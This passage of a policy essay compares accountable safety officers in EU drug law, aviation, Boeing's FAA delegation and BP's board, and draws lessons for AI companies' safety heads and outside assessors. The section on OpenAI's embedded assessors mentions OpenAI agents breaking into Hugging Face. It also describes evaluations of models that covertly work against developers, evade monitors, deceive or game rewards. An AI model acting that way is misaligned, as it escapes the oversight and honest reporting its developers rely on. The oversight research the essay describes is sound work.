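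| Registration | The company gives details in its application for a manufacturing licence | The QPPV registers with EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects |
| Authority in the company | The company must enable the QP to do the job, for instance by providing facilities | The company must ensure "sufficient authority to influence" its safety monitoring |
| Availability | At least one at the company's disposal "permanently and continuously" | Permanently at the company's disposal, and reachable by regulators around the clock |
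| Back-up | Only another QP can certify | The company must document who steps in |
| Penalties | National authorities may suspend the QP once disciplinary proceedings begin | National law sets them, and they fall mainly on the company |

A company must tell the regulator immediately if it unexpectedly replaces its batch QP. The European Commission requires a master file containing the QPPV's CV, contact details and back-up arrangements, and inspectors can ask to see the file.

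These rules do not give either officer a fixed term or the protection from dismissal that German law gives data protection officers. The directive also lets a licence holder with the right qualifications act as their own batch QP. That may be reasonable for a pharmacist with a tiny laboratory, but it means the same person sells the drug and checks it.

### One batch of tablets

Suppose a factory in Ireland makes 500,000 tablets. The medicine's licence already specifies where the ingredients come from, how the factory makes the tablets and what tests they must pass. One test requires them to contain between 95% and 105% of the dose on the label.

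The finished tablets stay in quarantine while the batch QP reviews them. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, lists 21 matters that the QP is responsible for but may delegate. These include audits of suppliers, complete production records, test results, and investigations into anything unusual. The QP must personally ensure that the site's licence permits certification, that the company has met any extra national requirements, and that the certification is recorded in a register. The register stays available to inspectors for at least five years.

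The QP therefore relies heavily on other people's work and must have continuing assurance that this reliance is justified. If several factories handle the batch, their QPs can divide the responsibility in a written agreement. If the tablets come from outside the EU, a laboratory in the EU must normally test them again.

Suppose a mixing machine ran for ten minutes too long, and the tablets contain 98% of the labelled dose. The QP may still certify them if an investigation finds that the error had a negligible effect on quality, safety and effectiveness. If the tablets contain only 94%, the QP can't certify them, because this discretion covers only batches that meet their registered specification. The factory manager can dispute the effect of the mixing error, but has grounds to challenge the 94% result only if the test was faulty.

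### One cluster of reports

Some months later, hospitals in Spain and Poland report that 11 patients taking the tablets have developed liver failure. The QPPV's staff record each case. The company must report serious reactions to EudraVigilance within 15 days and non-serious ones within 90 days.

The staff then look for similar cases. In its *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) says it expects companies to use EudraVigilance data to check whether a suspected new risk, called a signal, is worth pursuing and to evaluate it. If the risk appears to require prompt action, EMA's guidance gives the company three working days to notify the authorities. If a signal that the authorities validated themselves needs further analysis, they have 30 days to confirm it. EMA's safety committee can then ask the company for all the information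 it has and recommend a warning, a restriction or withdrawal.

The QPPV cannot halt sales by withholding a signature, so their leverage comes from the deadlines. An executive who wants to keep the liver cases quiet until after a sales conference has to ask the QPPV to break the law. The company must also keep records of how and when it decided what to do about a safety concern.

### Why the signature gives an employee power

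A safety head who can only advise has to persuade someone else to stop a release, whereas a qualified person (QP) can keep a batch of drugs in quarantine by not signing its certificate, because shipping it without one is illegal. An executive who wants to sell the batch then has to take a further step, such as replacing the QP, which means telling the regulator, or finding another QP willing to certify the batch in the register under their own name.

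The signature also makes it easier for a QP to refuse an impatient boss without seeming disloyal, because the QP can say that signing might end their career.

But a large company may have several qualified persons and can look for a lenient one. If each of five would independently certify a doubtful batch 20% of the time, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The directive's register records certifications. An AI company copying it should also record refusals, and require any second certifier to respond in writing to the first one's reasons for refusing.

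### Roche's unread reports

In June 2012 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) announced that British inspectors had found about 80,000 reports at Roche that nobody had assessed for possible side effects. The reports, some dating from 1997, came from an American support programme for patients taking medicines made by Genentech, which Roche owns. They included 15,161 deaths. Roche had not checked whether these patients had died of the diseases they were being treated for, though many may well have.

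EMA finished reviewing the reports in November 2013 and found no reason to change its view of the medicines' benefits and risks. It had also begun proceedings that could have led to a fine of up to 5% of Roche's EU sales.

European law already required Roche to have a QPPV, with a legal duty to monitor side effects. But the QPPV never received these reports, which stayed with a patient-support programme on another continent. Something similar could happen at an AI company if customer service received reports of dangerous answers and nobody passed them to the head of safety.

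The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025), which has applied in full since February 2026, tightens the rules for outside contractors. Their contracts must describe how they exchange safety data with the company, and the contractors must accept audits and inspections. The company's own audits must together cover all its safety monitoring. These audits might find a forgotten programme, but only if it is on the list of what to audit.

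### Mediator

Servier, a French drug company, sold Mediator from 1976 until France suspended it in November 2009. It was licensed mainly for people with diabetes, but doctors widely prescribed it for weight loss. The drug damaged heart valves, and estimates of deaths in France range from about 500 to 2,000. Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, did much to expose the harm by comparing patients at her hospital.

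The body turns Mediator into norfenfluramine. It makes the same substance from fenfluramine, another Servier drug, which the company withdrew in 1997 because of heart-valve damage. In 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and manslaughter. In 2023 an appeal court also convicted it of fraud and ordered it to repay more than €400 million to health insurers. The French medicines agency was also fined for acting too slowly.

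France has stricter rules on accountable individuals than the EU requires. A drug company there must have a *pharmacien responsable*, a pharmacist in top management who is personally liable for the company's compliance with medicines law. That seniority and liability didn't prevent the heart damage caused by the drug Mediator. Batch certification couldn't have prevented it either, because tablets can match their specification exactly and still damage the heart. The people who could compare side effects across products were best placed to act, along with the regulator, which could have withdrawn the drug years earlier.

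### American and British alternatives

American drug law requires companies to have a quality control unit that can approve or reject every batch, but it doesn't require a named individual to certify each one. The company decides who works in the unit. Using a unit avoids depending on one person's judgment, but it also gives the people in it less personal reason to reject a batch and less protection when they do.

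Individual liability applies after the fact and targets people higher in the company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and found them again after the company had been warned. Park said he had relied on subordinates to fix the problem. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction under the federal food and drug law, for which he had been fined $250.

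Under the Park doctrine, prosecutors must show that an executive's position carried the authority to prevent or correct a violation, and that the executive failed to do so. They don't have to prove that the executive knew about it. An executive who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence. The penalties can be harsher than Park's. Two executives of an Iowa egg producer received three-month jail sentences after a salmonella outbreak in 2010, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

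Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, regulators must approve the people in a bank's most important posts, including the chief executive and the chief risk officer, before they start. Each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one person's area, regulators can penalise that person, but only if they show that he or she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

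In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system. Neither man was a risk officer. The British system seems stronger for holding the managers who run the business accountable, because a rule aimed only at safety staff would let everyone else blame the safety staff.

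### What the new EU legislation changes

The European Parliament gave final approval to new medicines legislation on November 25, 2026. It enters into force on December 23, and most of it will apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines.

The compromise text from the Council of the European Union (2026), circulated in February, keeps the batch QP and the certification register. It requires the QP to live and work in the EU and extends the job to decentralised sites, which carry out some manufacturing or testing away from the main factory. The QP would have to supervise those sites, audit them regularly and visit them in person.

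A QP who covers more sites is responsible for more places where something can go wrong. The text partly offsets this by requiring the main site to have resources in proportion to the number and activity of the other sites, and the company to provide access to electronic systems and documents. It also makes the personal penalty heavier, since a suspension would apply to all the manufacturing licences concerned.

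### Blame, caution and scarce candidates

Naming one responsible person makes that person easy to blame. A QP may sign off a batch after a supplier has falsified its records, and executives may then present the signature as the whole problem. *Annex 16* limits this by leaving ultimate responsibility for a medicine's safety, quality and effectiveness with the company that holds its licence. The QP is responsible only for whether the batch complied.

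A QPPV's lack of power to carry out their duties is harder to fix. A QPPV with "sufficient authority" on an organisation chart may still have no vote on the budget. Some companies use an outside QPPV instead of employing one, and PharmaLex's *Qualified Person for Pharmacovigilance (QPPV)* advertises this service. An outside QPPV doesn't depend on the client for promotion and may have seen more problems than an in-house one. But the client can decline to renew the contract, and a contractor is less likely to hear about a neglected set of reports in another department. The Park doctrine is fairer in this respect, because an executive's liability depends on what that executive had the power to do.

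Personal liability can also make people too cautious. A QP who releases a bad batch may lose their career, but delaying a good batch for a month mostly hurts patients, who will never know who caused the shortage. A clear specification helps because the QP then knows when it is safe to sign. An officer asked to certify something vague has good reason to refuse, or to demand so much documentation that the decision comes too late to be useful.

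Strict qualifications also shrink the pool of candidates. According to *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*, the reform moves the QP's qualification rules into an annex without bringing "a real relief". The problem is worse in AI, which has no equivalent of a pharmacy degree. The few people who could assess whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon already have other offers. Threatening them with ruin would probably leave the job to people who are reckless or can't find other work.

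### What an AI officer could certify

The regulator decides whether a medicine is safe enough to sell, and the batch qualified person confirms that each batch matches what the regulator approved. An AI model has no approved specification to match, so a safety head who certified a model as "safe" would be doing both jobs, with far less evidence than a drug regulator has.

They could still certify narrower facts:

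- The model going on sale is the version the testers examined, with the same safeguards.
- Staff ran every test that the company's safety framework requires, and the board has all the results.
- Nobody loosened a limit after seeing the results without the board's approval.
- The file includes every unresolved objection from the safety function.

The version check is the closest match to a batch certificate. Companies can keep training a model after testing it, or change its filters after launch, and each change is a little like a new batch. A digital fingerprint of the model's files would show within minutes whether they had changed, but someone would still have to judge which changes were big enough to require new tests.

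In the imagined dispute ten days before launch, what the safety head could sign would depend largely on whether the board had set a limit in advance. If the board had required the filter to withstand 100 hours of skilled attack and the testers got past it in 30, the safety head couldn't sign, just as a QP can't sign for tablets at 94%. Without a limit, the safety head could certify only that the test took place and what it found. The chief executive could then release the model, but the result would be on file.

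An AI company could also have an equivalent of the QPPV, since many dangers will appear only after release. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A named officer with a right to see complaints, monitoring logs and security reports would make it less likely that evidence of such an incident goes unread in another department.

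### Who should be liable

If the safety head alone were liable for a disaster, the chief executive could use the safety head's signature to avoid blame. It makes more sense to divide liability by what each person controls. The safety head would be liable for knowingly or carelessly certifying something false, and the chief executive for the decision to release. A safety head who had recorded an honest objection and been overruled would not be liable for what followed.

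American accounting law offers a model for certifying facts without guaranteeing an outcome. After WorldCom and other frauds, Congress required chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' financial reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years, but executives are not imprisoned merely because their company loses money.

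A company could weaken either liability by promising to pay its officers' fines. British financial rules forbid this for fines imposed by the Financial Conduct Authority. An AI law could copy that ban but still let companies pay for officers' lawyers, since people who can't afford a defence may be afraid to take the job.

Recent AI rules have moved only a short way in this direction. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance with their safety protocols. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, under which the company pays the fines. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the member of management who supports and monitors risk management can't also be in charge of core business activities that may create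 severe risks, such as research and product development. But neither the New York bill nor the code makes a release unlawful without a named person's signature, the requirement that gives a batch QP most of their power.

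## Aviation safety offices and reviewers who answer to outsiders

A Qualified Person (QP) can keep a batch of medicine off the market by refusing to sign. An airline's head of safety cannot block a flight this way, but has direct access to the executive who controls the airline's money and staff. Some employees of aircraft makers approve their employer's planes on the government's behalf. In November 2026 OpenAI tried roughly the reverse by letting people from outside organisations work on its premises to check its safety claims.

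### The airline safety office

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets worldwide standards for safety management in Annex 19 to the treaty on civil aviation. An airline must have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards and controlling the risks they create. The accountable executive, usually the chief executive, answers for the whole system, and a safety manager runs it day to day. ICAO's guidance recommends that the safety manager report directly to the accountable executive and hold no conflicting job.

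American airlines must employ a full-time director of safety, according to eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter*. The airline describes the director's duties and authority in its manual. If the post falls vacant, the airline has 10 days to tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Silicon Valley Bank went about eight months without a chief risk officer. An AI company could easily promise to announce a comparable vacancy as quickly as an airline does. The regulations require specific experience of the chief pilot and the directors of operations and maintenance, but only general competence of the director of safety.

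Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations contains the American rules on safety management. According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, an airline's accountable executive must, "irrespective of other functions", have final authority over its operations and control the money and staff they need. Other managers advise the executive on how well the safety management system works and what needs improving. The airline must specify which levels of management may accept a safety risk, so a junior manager can't quietly accept a large one.

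Airlines have had to follow Part 5 since 2018. The FAA expanded the rule in 2024, giving charter airlines, commuter airlines, air tour operators and certain aircraft manufacturers one to three years to set up their own systems (FAA, 2024). The manufacturers covered, such as Boeing, hold both the approval for a design and the approval to build it. FAA's *SMS for Design and Manufacturing Organizations* attributes the change partly to an order from Congress and partly to recommendations from accident investigators.

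### How a hazard report travels

Suppose a pilot landing at night notices that new lights make a taxiway look like the runway. She reports it through the confidential system that her airline must have so employees can raise hazards without fear of reprisal. Many airlines send such reports to a committee with one member each from the airline, the employees' union and the FAA. The FAA generally doesn't punish honest mistakes that pilots report this way, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or deliberate recklessness.

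Safety staff then look for similar reports and judge how likely a wrong landing is and how bad it would be. The flight operations department, which is responsible for the risk, proposes a remedy, such as a warning to crews. A manager with enough authority for a risk of that size decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Since 2024, the airline has also had to notify anyone outside it who could remove the hazard, in this case the airport. The safety staff keep monitoring reports to see whether the warning worked.

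Suppose six more pilots report the same confusion, and the director of safety wants to stop night landings there at a cost of $400,000 a month. The director of operations thinks another warning would be enough. The accountable executive can hear both and has the money and authority to settle the matter. An executive who has heard the safety director's concern also can't later truthfully claim ignorance of it, as senior NASA officials could after the Challenger accident.

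The director of safety's direct line to the accountable executive helps most when bad news would otherwise not get past middle management. It does much less to address a conflict of interest, because the accountable executive is also responsible for the airline's profits. Part 5 gives the director of safety no fixed term, no protection from dismissal and no right to meet with the board. Under the same arrangement at an AI company, the head of safety would report to the chief executive, who might already have announced a launch date.

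An airline's safety office probably needs less independence than an AI company's. Airlines collect large numbers of reports about small hazards, so a pattern can show up before anyone dies, and passengers and insurers react quickly to a crash. An AI company might get only one warning of a catastrophic danger, and much of the harm would fall on people who never used its product.

### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

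An aircraft maker needs the FAA's approval for a new design, and each finished plane needs an airworthiness certificate before an airline can fly it. The FAA has never had enough engineers to do all this work, so it lets company employees do much of the checking under a system called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that ending delegation to industry would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

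The FAA used to appoint individual Boeing engineers as its representatives and deal with them directly. In 2009 it gave Boeing an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which let a unit inside the company act for the FAA, with members chosen by Boeing. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office overseeing them had about 45 people, or one for every 33 members.

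Boeing paid these delegates, and Boeing managers rated their work. Delegates exercised the government's authority when they refused an approval, but they were refusing colleagues at the company that decided their raises. In one respect, they were still in a stronger position than an AI company's safety head, because Boeing legally needed the approvals they could refuse.

### Pressure before the 737 MAX crashes

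Two new Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on a single sensor's reading, and pilots had not learned about it in training.

Investigators for the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee reported on the plane's development in September 2020. They obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the delegates who responded had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show how often delegates gave in to the pressure.

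In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing delegates knew about this and did not tell the FAA. It also found that Boeing learned in 2017 that an alert meant to warn pilots when sensors disagreed did not work on most of the planes. A delegate went along with a plan to postpone the repair until 2020, and the FAA did not learn of the fault until after the first crash.

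Nobody has shown that pressure caused the delegates' silence in these cases. They may have thought the matters were minor, as many of their colleagues did. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two other employees, both technical pilots, had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and the deception affected what the agency required in pilot training. More independence for the delegates wouldn't have stopped those two pilots, but a delegate who felt free to call the FAA might have given the agency the correct information.

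### The 2020 law and the expert panel

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new delegate who works on aircraft design. Neither the agency nor the company may forbid delegates to talk to FAA staff. The law also bans supervisors at makers of large passenger planes from interfering with a delegate's work, and makes violators personally liable for civil penalties.

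Congress defined interference as blatant or egregious behaviour such as harassment and threats, or giving delegates other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA. A manager who shouts at a delegate plainly breaks this rule, but one who gives the delegate a slightly smaller raise every year probably doesn't, or at least it would be hard to prove.

The law also set up a panel of 24 experts, which reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewed over 250 people. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the management of its delegates and reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But it found that opportunities remained, particularly in how the company set salaries and ranked people for temporary layoffs. It also found that senior managers and other employees saw Boeing's safety culture differently.

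These findings strengthen the case for letting outside directors set the pay of safety staff at an AI company. A published pay scale would also give managers less room to retaliate quietly, and the company could require the board's consent before laying off safety staff.

### Penalties and the return of Boeing's authority

In September 2025 the FAA proposed about $3.1 million in penalties for violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. During that period a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. Most of the violations concerned quality control. The FAA also alleged that an employee outside the ODA unit had pressured a delegate to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, even though the delegate had determined that it did not meet the standards.

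The alleged pressure came almost three years after Congress banned supervisors from interfering. Boeing's revenue was $66.5 billion in 2024, so the proposed penalties equaled about 25 minutes of sales. A fine of that size would do little to deter the company, although the publicity might. The fine would matter more to a supervisor who had to pay it personally.

The FAA's power to take work back has had more effect. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, and its own inspectors checked each plane instead. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume the work in alternate weeks. Boeing regained full authority in July 2026 (Claims Journal, *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly*, 2026), for all new 737 MAX and 787 planes (AP, *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes after years of safety efforts*,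 2026).

*FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the decision followed an eight-month review of production and quality systems. Better production makes it less likely that a delegate will have to refuse a plane, but it doesn't show that the delegate would feel safe refusing one. Repeating the 2016 survey could test that more directly.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

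OpenAI's embedded assessors work for other organisations, so OpenAI doesn't decide their promotions. Support for embedding outside assessors grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic pledged to admit outside evaluators and give them the same access as employees, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on September 12. OpenAI announced four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

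| Organisation | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models | What happens inside models during training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures its own tests missed |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of its success |

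The four assignments differ in how much freedom they allow. METR would choose its own priorities within the selected training run, according to OpenAI's description in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which looks like contract work to Mowshowitz. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, a sign that it values its independence. But an assessor that might later sell itself to the company it assesses has a possible conflict of interest.

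Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a team of six from Apollo works inside OpenAI for four months. The team looks for signs that training rewards models for undermining human control, that tests can provoke such behaviour, or that it has already happened during internal use. It also checks whether monitors could spot the reasoning behind such behaviour. For the first stage, OpenAI agreed to give the team access to unreleased models, training data and records of flagged behaviour, and to researchers who can explain them.

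Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of a reviewer's terms. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can see the models' raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's answers, much like the list of refused documents that an internal auditor could give a board.

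### Money, disputes and publication

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, which removes one reason to please the company. OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and desks. It also approves the individual assessors and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company needs some say over who sees its secrets, but it could use a vague confidentiality objection to exclude a tough critic. Written reasons for each rejection, copied to the board, would make that harder. OpenAI's protocols also cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which can make it harder for an assessor to move between checking a company and working for it.

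Disputes over access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also go directly to the committee, which receives Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This is a strong reporting line by the standards of internal audit, because executives can't edit the version the directors read.

The public will see less than the committee. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI receives the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found a serious flaw in a model ten days before launch, it could warn the committee but not publish the finding.

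Apollo Research agreed to similar limits. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions, so readers would know that information was missing but not what it was.

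OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), which describes seven principles the company released in September. Delaying publication makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but if a finding bears on whether to release a model, delay makes sense only if the release waits too.

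### How far access falls short of the promise

Altman promised "employee-like access", but the pilot provides much less. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. WNYC's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* includes her criticism and that of Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, who called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

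OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot as credible and valuable voluntary work, but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

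A narrow first pilot is defensible. An assessor with unrestricted access to Slack would see customers' secrets and employees' private complaints, most of it irrelevant to safety. METR can probably learn more about a training run from its records than from months of Slack messages. But records contain only what somebody chose to log, and Von Arx argues that conversations with employees reveal things an outsider would not think to ask about.

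The rule on conversations may therefore matter more than the missing Slack account. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Such an employee could not discuss concerns about a manager with the assessors without the company knowing. By Korbak's account, OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, so employees have reason to be careful. Congress took the opposite approach with Boeing, which may not forbid delegates to contact the FAA.

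OpenAI could let any employee speak privately to an assessor about safety while forbidding the assessor to publish secrets. Some employees would use these conversations to raise ordinary workplace grievances, which assessors could pass on or ignore.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. The published terms give Transluce a way to reach the directors, but no power to delay a release.

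### Who can end the arrangement

| | Boeing's delegates | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Boeing | An outside organisation |
| Selection | Boeing proposes new design delegates and the FAA approves them | Transluce proposes its staff and OpenAI approves them |
| Main power | Refusing an approval that the law requires | Reporting to the board's committee and publishing |
| Who controls whether it continues | The FAA | OpenAI and the assessor, by agreement |

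Federal law lets the FAA withdraw a delegation at any time, for any reason it considers appropriate, and the agency can also shorten one. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's for three years. Boeing couldn't avoid FAA review by giving up its delegation, because it would still need the agency's approval for its planes and might wait much longer for it.

The FAA would find it hard to end the whole arrangement because it could not quickly replace 1,500 experienced people. Taking back the job of issuing certificates for two types of plane was easier, since its inspectors could check finished planes one at a time. A regulator that delegates work needs to keep enough staff to do at least part of it, or it cannot credibly threaten to take that work back.

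OpenAI's pilots end automatically after a set period. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce's announcement does not specify whether either side can stop the first assessment early. Even without a formal right to stop it, OpenAI could refuse further access or decline a second round. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, but Mowshowitz observes that nobody forced the company to do it.

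An assessor who hopes to return next year has some reason to avoid a quarrel, much like a safety head awaiting reappointment. Publicity gives assessors some protection, because they can describe their working conditions and a sudden cancellation would look bad. How much it protects them depends on whether customers, investors or legislators care at the time. A law requiring review by licensed outside verifiers would give OpenAI less freedom to end outside review.

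Without such a law, a company could still make ending the assessor's contract slower and more visible. The contract could run for two years, covering several model releases, and the company could pay the fee into a separate account at the start. Only the board's safety committee could end the contract early, after hearing from the assessor, and both sides would publish their reasons within a week. Unless the assessor had actually leaked secrets, it would keep its access during that process, so that executives couldn't cancel the contract in the week before a launch and explain themselves afterwards.

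## Safety directors on company boards after industrial disasters

A safety head or outside assessor may get a warning to the board and find that nobody there understands it. After disasters at BP, Boeing and the California utility PG&E, outsiders pressed each company to bring more safety knowledge onto its board.

A safety director is a board member from outside management whom the company chooses for technical knowledge of safety. An airline's director of safety has a similar title but is an employee.

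| Role | Chosen for | Vote on the board | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent director under stock exchange rules | Having no material ties to the company | Yes | Shareholders, or the board by not renominating them |
| Safety director | Technical safety knowledge | Yes | Shareholders, or the board by not renominating them |
| Outside monitor | Expertise in the problem under review | No | The company, court or regulator that arranged the appointment |

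A safety director has both knowledge of refineries and a vote on the board, and the chief executive can't simply dismiss them. Stock exchange rules don't require independent directors to know anything about refineries, and a monitor may know a great deal about them but can't vote on the budget. However, the safety director's job is part-time, and the director has only one of about ten votes and relies on employees for nearly all their information.

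### BP before and after Deepwater Horizon

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and ignited, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates such accidents but can't issue fines or orders, concluded that BP's directors had not overseen safety effectively. Executives had told the refinery to cut its 2005 budget by another 25% despite three major accidents there in 2004, according to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*.

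BP mostly tracked personal safety, which covers injuries such as falls and cuts, rather than process safety, which covers the rare fires, explosions and leaks that can kill many people at once. A refinery can have very few falls and still be close to an explosion. The CSB's chair, Carolyn Merritt, said BP's executives and board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" audits of process safety, as Claims Journal's *U.S. Regulator* (2007) reported. An expert director would be more useful if the board received the audits but failed to respond, since even an expert can't respond to an audit that never arrives.

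BP received two recommendations about its board in early 2007. A panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker, which BP had set up and paid for at the CSB's urging, recommended that an independent monitor report to the board every year for at least five years, according to Chemical Processing's *Panel blasts BP's safety practices*. BP accepted, and announced in May that it had chosen Duane Wilson, a retired refining executive who had served on the panel (BP, 2007). He reported to the chair of the board's safety committee. The CSB recommended that BP appoint a director with professional experience of both refinery operations and process safety, and put that person on the same committee.

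BP had still not appointed such a director on April 20, 2010, when oil and gas burst out of its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people. No independent member of the safety committee had a professional background in offshore drilling either, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016).

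The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) went only as far as calling it a legitimate question whether the missing director would have prevented the second disaster. A refinery expert might have known little about deepwater wells, and no director could have corrected the rig's crew when they misread a pressure test on the evening of the disaster. The director could have had more influence over slower decisions. For instance, BP's performance contracts for managers rewarded drilling speed and completed wells more than safety, and their safety measures mostly counted personal injuries. The safety committee's quarterly data on process safety also had gaps, and the CSB argues that members without the right background had to rely on employees to point out those gaps.

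Wilson had the right background, and he advised that committee. But BP had hired him to monitor its five American refineries, and the next disaster happened on a drilling rig. The case gives no direct evidence on whether safety directors work, because BP didn't have the one the CSB had asked for. It shows that a monitor's remit can be too narrow, and that a company can put off a recommendation for three years when the agency that made it has no power to enforce it. Investigators could also have given the board more attention. According to a Belfer Center article, the national commission on the spill ignored the role of BP's directors altogether.

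In November 2010, BP announced that Frank Bowman would join its board (BP, 2010). Bowman was a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and served on the Baker panel. His experience was in a dangerous industry, though not in oil. He was still on the safety committee in March 2018 (BP, 2018). The CSB closed its recommendation in May 2016, nine years after making it, as an "acceptable alternative action", citing several new directors with relevant backgrounds and an independent refinery expert who advised the committee.

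BP's new chief executive, Bob Dudley, created a safety and operational risk division in 2010. The division placed its own specialists in the operating units and could intervene in the units' technical work. It answered to Dudley, so it was independent of the people running wells and refineries but not of top management.

BP has not had another disaster on the scale of the first two, although a 2022 fire at a refinery it ran near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers. The lack of a larger disaster is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because a company that averaged one every ten years would still have about a one-in-five chance of going 16 years without one. BP also sold the Texas City refinery in 2013.

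### The duty to have a system

The CSB could only recommend changes to BP's board, but shareholders can sue. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can bring a claim on the company's behalf against directors who failed to oversee it, and any damages go to the company. Since the *Caremark* case in 1996, shareholders have had to show that directors acted in bad faith, which is much harder than showing that they did a poor job.

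In June 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court strengthened this duty in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold contaminated products linked to three deaths in 2015. The court let a shareholder's claim proceed because the alleged facts suggested that the directors had no "reasonable board-level system of monitoring and reporting" on food safety, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors*.

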